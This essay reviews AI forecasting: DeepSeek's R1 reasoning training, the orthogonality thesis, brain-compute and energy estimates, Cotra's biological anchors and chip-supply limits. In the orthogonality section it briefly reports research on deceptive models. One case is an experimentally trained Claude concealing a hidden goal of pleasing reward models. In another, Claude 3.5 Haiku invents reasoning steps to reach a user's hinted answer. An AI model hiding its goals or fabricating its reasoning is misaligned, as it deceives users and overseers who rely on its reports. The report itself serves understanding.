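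DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model without the usual first step of learning from human examples of reasoning. It argued that copying people limits a model to their level and keeps it from finding better, "non-human-like reasoning pathways". R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, well above the average human competitor's. Its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

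R1-Zero still reasoned partly like a person because it started from a model pretrained on human text. As training went on, it more often wrote "wait" and went back over its reasoning, as a person might. The algorithm also penalised it for straying too far from a reference copy of itself. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 training steps, so the model could still end up far from where it started.

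For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek pulled the reasoning back towards human habits. It began with thousands of examples written in a conversational, human style, and added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the intended language / all words.

If 900 of 1,000 words are in English when the intended language is English, the reward is 0.9. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek then trained R1 to match human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. But it used another of its models to judge which of two answers was more helpful, so R1 learned some of those preferences indirectly.

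Developers therefore partly decide how closely a model resembles people. A company that sells tutoring may give up a little accuracy for reasoning that pupils can follow, while one that only needs valid proofs may not. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy calling today's models "ghosts or spirits" because they learn by imitating people instead of by evolution. Karpathy adds that developers could and should make them more like animals over time.

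### Whether machines will want what people want

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, rests on the idea that a system needs two separate things to pursue a goal, namely predictions of what each action will lead to and a ranking of the results. In decision theory, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome),

where P is the probability of each outcome and U is how much the system values it. Better predictions make the system more capable, but they don't determine U. A chess engine whose programmer reversed the sign of U would use all its skill to lose. On this view, a machine could understand people perfectly and still not care about them.

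The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, is about which systems are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Its critics argue that language models will tend to inherit human goals from human data. To predict what a worried parent will write next, a model has to represent what worried parents want, and developers can then train it to act as a considerate assistant. Strange goals would still be possible, but most would be far from where this training starts.

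The weak point in this objection is that a model can represent a goal without having it. A model also learns the goals of swindlers from the same text. Karpathy calls it a "shape shifter" that can imitate any part of its training data, so its behavior depends heavily on which character later training brings out.

Anthropic describes an experiment that supports the thesis. Researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of the automated systems that score models during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked. Developers were therefore able to give a model trained on human data a goal that no person is born with. Because they did this deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such goals arise by accident.

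Ordinary behaviour is harder to interpret. When users gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to the suggested answer. Karpathy's account predicts this, because selecting models for users' approval rewards agreement. But people also invent reasons for what they already believe, and the model may have learned to do this from their writing.

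Goals and abilities may also be less separate in practice than the formula implies. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions work like a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong.

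After losing his emotions, the man was still good at puzzles, as the thesis would lead us to expect, but he could no longer run his own life. Sutskever isn't sure whether pretraining can give a model an equivalent of emotions. If it can't, developers may have to build one before machines can manage long projects well, but they wouldn't have to copy fear, hunger or the desire for status.

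## The brain as a yardstick for computing and energy

The human brain learns languages, makes plans and proves theorems on about 20 watts, the power of a small light bulb. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* estimates that the brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, or 1.67 million joules. Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 19 joules per second, or 19 watts. Other estimates go as low as 12 watts.

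Forecasters use the brain as a yardstick because it shows that human-level thought needs little power in principle. It doesn't show that silicon chips can think with as little power. The brain's computing is also much harder to estimate than its power use, because the brain has no central clock and doesn't work by doing arithmetic on stored numbers.

### How many operations a second

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to do any task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

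The range is wide mainly because neuroscientists disagree about how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each of which fires or stays silent depending on the signals it receives. A computer imitating them needs

neurons × operations per step × steps per second.

| How the computer treats a neuron | Operations per step | Steps per second | Operations per second, whole brain |
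|---|---|---|---|
| As a simple unit, like those in AI networks | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
| As a simplified cell that fires in realistic patterns | 13 | 1,000 | about 10^15 |
| As a cell with realistic electrical currents | 120 | 10,000 | about 10^17 |
| As a neural network trained to imitate one very detailed cell | 10^7 | 1,000 | 10^21 |

Carlsmith suspects that even 10^17 is more than the tasks require, partly because simple models have predicted real neurons' firing fairly well. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites a figure of at least 10^17 for the brain but warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally.

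Estimating computing power by counting parts can also mislead. A V100, an older AI chip, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks 10^9 times a second. Assuming one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations a second, but the chip performs about 10^14, 200,000 times fewer. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to think that estimates of the brain's computing power based on counts of neurons and synapses could be far too high, though an estimate that misses something important about neurons could be too low.

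Nvidia's H100 chip performs just under 10^15 operations a second at full speed and draws 700 watts. If it achieves 40 per cent of full speed in practice, or 4 × 10^14, and servers, network and cooling double the power to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second would require two and a half chips and 3.5 kilowatts, 175 times the brain's power. On the same assumptions, his plausible range would require between 35 watts, not far above the brain's power, and 350 kilowatts.

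### A training run and twenty years of a brain

100,000 chips take 694 hours, or about 29 days, to complete a training run of 10^26 operations if each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the site draws 140 megawatts, so the run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours.

Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so a brain drawing 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours by the age of 20. The training run uses about 28,000 times as much.

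Carlsmith's estimate can be used to split this gap into the number of operations and the energy each one uses. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in 20 years. The training run performs about 160 times as many, and each one uses about 175 times as much energy. If the brain's work is worth 10^17 operations a second instead, the training run performs only 1.6 times as many, and nearly all of the gap comes from the chips' inefficiency. Nobody knows which part of the gap is larger. Better training methods would do most to reduce the number of operations, and better chips would do most to reduce the energy per operation.

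The 3.5 megawatt-hours a brain uses in 20 years leave out most of what made it capable, including the evolution behind a newborn's brain and the energy used by the brains of the parents, teachers and authors a child learns from. They also leave out the rest of the body, which the brain needs. The brain takes 19 to 24 per cent of the body's energy at rest, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, so a whole person uses about 100 watts, or 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. But the model also benefits from other people's brains, since people wrote most of its training data.

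The comparison's largest omission is that a developer can copy a trained model and run it for millions of people at once, while a person who has studied for 20 years can work in only one place. Dividing the 97 gigawatt-hours used in training among ten million users gives 9.7 kilowatt-hours each, about what a brain uses in 20 days. Each answer takes additional energy, so for a popular model the efficiency of inference may matter more than the training run.

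### What a game costs

ARC Prize made an energy comparison for its ARC-AGI-3 games, which GPT-6 Astra almost completely solved in September 2026. People attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. A 20-watt brain uses 30 watt-hours in that time, which would cost 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or about 0.07 cents a game. Astra's test runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each.

A run covers many games, but this explains little of the difference. The brain's electricity would cost nine cents even for all 135 games in the benchmark, which is more than any of these runs included.

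Most of the difference comes from comparing a price with an energy cost. The nine cents covers only electricity, while the price of running Astra also has to help cover chips, buildings, staff and research. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 a session, or $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, mostly for their time and willingness to take part. At that rate, paying people to attempt all 135 games would cost about $1,700. Astra's cheapest run cost nearly 200,000 times as much as the brain's electricity, but only about ten times as much as paying people.

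The price of a chip helps separate the two measures for the machine. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reported that an H100 sold for $30,000 and that running it for five years would take about $3,000 of electricity. If Astra's price covered only chips and electricity in that proportion, about $1,600 of the $17,332 would be for electricity. Unless OpenAI sells below cost, the true amount is probably lower, because the price also covers other costs. Even a tenth of $1,600 would be far more than nine cents, so the brain is still much more efficient at these games.

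Software also affects the cost. Among runs of the same model on the same games, the most expensive used the standard set-up with no reasoning, and the cheapest used maximum reasoning with OpenAI's context management, which let the model reuse its earlier work.

### An argument for an energy ceiling

The brain's efficiency has led some researchers to argue that machines can't surpass people on present technology. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate the power a superintelligence would need as

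P = P_brain × f × G × s,

where P_brain is 12 watts, f is how many times less efficient computers are than brains, G is the number of people the machine has to outdo, and s is the margin by which it outdoes them. They set s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

They base f on the Blue Brain Project, which simulates brain tissue in fine biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts and more than eight hours. Scaling up to a human brain and correcting for the simulation's slow speed, they put f at 2.7 × 10^13. A machine three times as capable as one person would then need about 10^15 watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. A machine more capable than all of humanity would need billions of times more.

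The result depends almost entirely on f. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must carry out the same amount of computation, which they measure by the computing needed for a detailed simulation. That measure can greatly overstate the computation required, since simulating every transistor in a V100 takes vastly more computing than the chip itself delivers. They also accept that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, which would be enough to bring the single-person machine slightly below American capacity. If Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second is enough, three brains' worth of computing takes about 10 kilowatts.

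The amount of computing in a brain simulation looks like a poor guide to the amount that difficult thinking requires. Since 2023, models running in ordinary data centres have learned unfamiliar games, and in November 2026 Claude helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis. A defender of Stiefel and Coggan could say that Carlsmith's figure is itself a guess, and that nobody has built a machine with every human ability. Stiefel and Coggan also refuse to count success in limited domains as evidence, and they hold that clever algorithms can't be robust, flexible or adaptable, a position that was easier to maintain before these results.

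### Landauer's bound

Physics does set a minimum energy for ordinary computing. When a chip adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the answer, 5, it loses information, because 1 and 4 would have given the same answer. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases heat. For each bit, the energy is at least

E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is 3 × 10^−21 joules. A system with 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

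Carlsmith uses this minimum energy for erasing a bit to limit how much computing the brain could be doing. If each operation handled 8-bit numbers and erased about as many bits, 20 watts would allow about 10^21 operations a second. If each operation erased as many bits as the multiplication circuits in today's chips do, the limit would fall to about 10^19. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The number of bits erased is not a universal measure of how hard a computation is, and a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle avoid most of the energy use.

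Today's chips are far from the bound. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so each operation uses about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

### How far present chips can improve

Ordinary chips will probably stop improving long before they reach Landauer's bound. They are built from CMOS, the standard type of transistor circuit, and Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such circuits could become. They write the energy per operation as

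E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²).

The first term is the energy needed to switch N transistors at Q joules each. Q has to be at least 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor that switched using less energy would make too many errors. The second term is the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, assuming one wire per switch. C is the capacitance of each metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average wire length and V is the voltage.

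The energy spent on wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut that energy by a factor of 36. But at very low voltages "on" and "off" become hard to tell apart, and correcting the resulting errors would use up the savings.

Ho and colleagues tried many plausible values for each quantity, and their middle estimate leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement in efficiency over the H100. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Graphics chips had been doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

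At the middle estimate, a chip drawing 20 watts, about as much as the brain, would perform about 6 × 10^15 operations a second. That is more than the 10^15 Carlsmith estimates for the brain, so present technology might eventually match the brain using the same power, not counting cooling and the rest of the computer. If matching the brain takes 10^17 operations a second, the same chip technology would need about 340 watts.

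Besides reversible computers, the estimate excludes analog chips and chips that compute inside their memory, which could improve efficiency further. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that on current hardware, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. *Neuromorphic engineering* recommends copying the brain by interleaving memory with the parts that compute, which shortens the wires. The 200-fold figure is therefore a limit on one kind of chip, and a program that needs fewer operations can save energy on any kind.

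### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used estimates of the brain's computing to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report asked how many operations it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford them. She gave six possible answers to the question about training, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI lists their medians and the weight she gave each:

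| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that waits up to days for feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
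| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that waits up to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

For the lifetime anchor, a brain performing 10^15 operations a second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 operations. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineered things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

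The three horizon anchors multiply the number of operations a brain-sized network needs to process what a person takes in during one second by the number of examples it has to learn from and the length of each example. A model that predicts the next word learns at once whether it was right, but one learning to run a farm might have to wait for the harvest, so each of its examples takes far more computing.

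To turn these numbers into dates, Cotra projected how much computing developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. The forecast date is when developers can first afford the computing required. She estimated about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

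### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that we can infer little about machines from the anchors, because machines need not work as brains do. He expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. Carlsmith similarly concedes that the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's.

Cotra's defenders, as in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, reply that her forecast was never meant to give an exact date. Epoch AI describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force route, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive, since a better route would bring it sooner. Although the objection is therefore a good reason to distrust Cotra's median, it is not a good reason to expect AI later than she did.

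The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's forecast mostly restates an assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. Cotra let the price fall by a factor of a million, which the limits on chips make doubtful. If H100s cost nothing to make and became 200 times as efficient, the only remaining cost would be electricity, and computing would be roughly 2,000 times cheaper than in 2023. At Cotra's rate, prices would take almost 30 years to fall that far. This limit barely affects forecasts for the 2030s, but it weakens the later ones, which depend on reaching the highest anchors.

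### How the forecast has fared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. Her projections of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Her large mistake was about algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that reduce the computing needed for a given ability. She expected methods to become about 30 per cent more efficient a year, but the actual rate was about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings. She had also said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least.

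With this and some smaller errors, effective compute (operations adjusted for better methods) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At a steady rate, the time to reach an anchor is

years = log(operations needed / operations available) / log(yearly growth).

The largest model of 2020 took about 10^23 operations to train. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it will take about 21 years from then to reach the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 operations. At 10.7-fold a year, it will take about 11 years, which moves the date from 2041 to 2031. In 2025, John Crox made the correction properly, using Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model, and the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

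This record supports Cotra's method for projecting growth, but it doesn't test the anchors, because nobody will know how much computing transformative AI needs until someone builds it. So far, training runs have reached only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. The largest runs passed 10^26 operations in 2025. Methods had improved threefold a year for five years, so matching those runs with 2020 methods would take about 2 × 10^28 operations, slightly more than the lifetime anchor. The resulting models are very capable but haven't yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is consistent with the 5 per cent weight Cotra gave that anchor. The medium-horizon anchor is still about a million times higher.

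## Chips as a limit

Larger training runs need more chips, and through most of 2026 developers wanted more than suppliers could deliver. Almost every AI chip passes through the same few companies, so a shortage at one delays the others.

### Making an AI chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but another company's factory makes them. The factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds billions of transistors on it layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print features smaller than a virus. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Epoch AI estimates that new factory equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and that an upgraded factory needs about two years to produce well. ASML announced in July 2026 that it would expand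 its EUV capacity, but not until 2028.

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) processes about 90 per cent of the most advanced wafers. Manufacturers name each generation of chip technology after a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means that more transistors fit into the same area. Expansion is slow because chips must be made in clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin them. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, estimates that TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100 per cent, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. Customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028.

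In July 2026, TSMC raised its investment budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By October, it had nearly 20 factories under construction and expected to more than double its yearly 2 nm capacity in 2027 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of standard memory, so when these companies make more HBM, less memory is left for phones and laptops.

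In the last step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with thousands of fine connections. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI uses industry estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, almost five times as many.

The step that most limits chip production keeps changing. In 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers, so Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were limiting production. By May 2026 CNAS considered processor wafers and memory the tightest and thought packaging was easing. The 12 per cent is an average over the 3 to 5 nm generations, and the newest AI chips had since crowded onto the 3 nm lines. But in July TSMC's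 chief executive, C. C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

### How fast supply grows

Analysts measure the supply of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing speed. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

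Growth in computing capacity comes partly from making more chips and partly from making better ones. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 per cent to 800,000, while their total computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average chip was therefore about 21 per cent faster (2 / 1.65 = 1.21).

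In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing capacity of just over 15 million Nvidia H100s (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce the equivalent of another 23 million during 2026. Counting only operations may understate the growth, because newer chips also move data faster. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold by a measure that includes memory and communication between chips.

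The supply of chips is still growing more slowly than the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of full speed, 15 million H100s could perform about 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, so the run would have needed about 1 per cent of them for 100 days. If runs grow fivefold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 16 per cent after four years. Many companies share the world's chips and also need them to serve customers, so developers would run short long before the share approached 100 per cent.

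### The argument that chips set the pace

CNAS argues that chip production became a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026. Its case has four premises:

1. Developers want more computing than chipmakers can supply.
2. Very few companies can do each critical step, so buyers can't go elsewhere.
3. A new factory takes years, so this year's output depends on decisions from several years ago.
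4. Suppliers fear overbuilding, so they invest less than their customers ask them to.

CNAS also wants the United States to stop selling AI chips to China, and a shortage strengthens its case, so its premises need checking against other evidence.

Rental prices are the best evidence for the premise about demand. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but in 2026 the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years before. The hourly rent for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rose from about $4.40 in January to over $5.04 in March. Orders are less reliable evidence. Wei, who has to decide how much to build, said he believed what each customer told him about demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If two developers each order enough chips to serve the same million customers, the orders will add up to twice what those customers need.

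The premise about the small number of companies is the hardest to dispute. Wei said that a customer needs about five years to learn a chip manufacturer's technology, make test chips and prepare production. The limit may ease first in packaging, where Intel offers an alternative. Wei said he welcomed it because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. TSMC is also discussing a partnership with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but insists on operating any plant they share.

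Chip factories do take years to build, and *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (techsoda, 2026) quotes a figure of two to three. TSMC's new 3 nm factories are due to start volume production between early 2027 and 2028. Until then, it is increasing output from its existing factories by converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work and moving production between lines. AI companies have also outbid phone makers for existing capacity. Construction time therefore explains why supply can't rise suddenly to meet demand, but not why it would stop growing.

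Chipmakers' fear of overbuilding helps explain how the shortage began. During the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders lost money. TSMC and the large memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI rose sharply. By 2026 TSMC was less hesitant and expected to invest significantly more in 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. It also sent staff to check that American data centres would have the buildings and power to use its chips.

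The memory shortage is the strongest evidence for the argument. Repeated gluts have cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three, and the survivors cut investment in 2023 and 2024 while they were losing money. When AI demand rose, they couldn't expand quickly, and some memory prices increased more than 600 per cent in 2025. CNAS cites forecasts that the shortage would shrink the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory specifications of its next flagship chip. High prices give memory makers a strong reason to build, but a new factory takes years, whereas high prices reduce phone sales within months. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

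In April 2026 Wei said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that by October Wei could no longer tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders. The argument that chip supply limits AI is right about 2026 and probably about 2027. But computing capacity can still grow 2.5-fold a year under this constraint, so the shortage affects the pace and cost of AI and gives no reason to expect a ceiling.

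### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a training run would be technically feasible by 2030. Its answer was about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. It estimated separately what four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
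| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Present chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

To estimate the power required, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4 × 10^25 operations and a site of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would require

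27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts,

or about 6 gigawatts.

The central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single run, enough for 9 × 10^29 operations. The estimate allowed for competition between laboratories and for the chips they need to serve customers.

Epoch AI's estimate for data started from about 500 trillion words of unique text on the indexed web, which it expected to grow by half by 2030. Pictures, video and sound might triple the total. The range in operations is much wider than the range in tokens because developers usually enlarge a model along with its training data. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much data takes about 100 times as many operations.

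Latency is the time signals take to pass through the network and between chips. A model has to finish processing one batch of data before the algorithm can adjust its weights and start the next. If each batch needed at least one second, training on ten million batches would take at least about 116 days, however many chips the developer had. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little further benefit.

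Two years later, the chip estimate looks reasonable. At its ratio of chips to operations, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI now expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million a year by 2028. The evidence from training runs is less certain. A run of that size would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would reach that size between early and late 2029. But Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in mid-2026, and the same growth from then would reach it between early and late 2030. Companies also no longer publish many of these figures, so a larger run may have gone unreported.

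Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second. CNAS finds that power was the tighter constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chips became tighter in 2026. This shows how quickly the order can change, though it doesn't refute Epoch AI's forecast, which was about one very large training run in 2030. Epoch AI also forecast only what is feasible, and left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

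### Longer waits for larger projects

In a later essay, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing would soon slow because larger projects take longer to prepare:

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
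| A very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. The other half of the argument is that investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once when the returns are so uncertain. They will pay for one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next.

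Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but if each tenfold increase adds a year to the wait, the date moves to about 2035. Growth of 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34), so each yearly round adds 0.34 years to the wait. Over five rounds the extra waits are 0.34, 0.68, 1.03, 1.37 and 1.71 years, which add up to 5.1. Elsewhere in the essay Epoch AI uses eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and considers four months plausible. With four months, the delay would be only 1.7 years.

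Developers can also shorten the waits. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took up to two years. The leading developers have so far shown little sign of the predicted slowdown. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, which is already in the range where the predicted waits in the table are two years or more. But one company can grow this fast by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which it can't do indefinitely.

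Investors have been bolder than the argument assumes. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that wait for returns before expanding wouldn't spend this much. But once spending exceeds that cash, the five companies have to draw on savings or raise outside money, and lenders may insist on seeing returns first. So I think the argument is more likely to hold in the late 2020s than it was when Epoch AI made it.

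### China's shortage of chips

China has abundant electricity but few advanced chips, so it shows how far electricity can make up for a lack of them. One of its largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, including signs of moving fans on the cooling towers, to estimate when each building at the site began operating. Workers started clearing the land in October 2023, the first building was running by June 2025, and two more were running by August 2026. The site then had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, used 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and had cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an increase of 74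 per cent in a year and a half. At the recent global rate, new capacity would quadruple in that time.

Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, needs about 1.6 kilowatts for each. A country with cheap, plentiful electricity can accept the higher power use, but extra electricity doesn't make up for a lack of chips.

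Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use HBM made in China. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

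The other 750,000 use slower memory, and Huawei designed them for the part of inference where memory speed matters least. When a model reads a client's receipts, it processes many tokens together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. When the model writes the tax return, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch its weights again for each, so slow memory slows it down much more. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for chips that generate text.

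More memory alone won't close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would have produced about one two-hundredth of Nvidia's computing capacity in 2026, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte (73 × 2.7 ≈ 197). By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte to rise to 9 times because its chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Nvidia would still have about 100 times Huawei's computing capacity.

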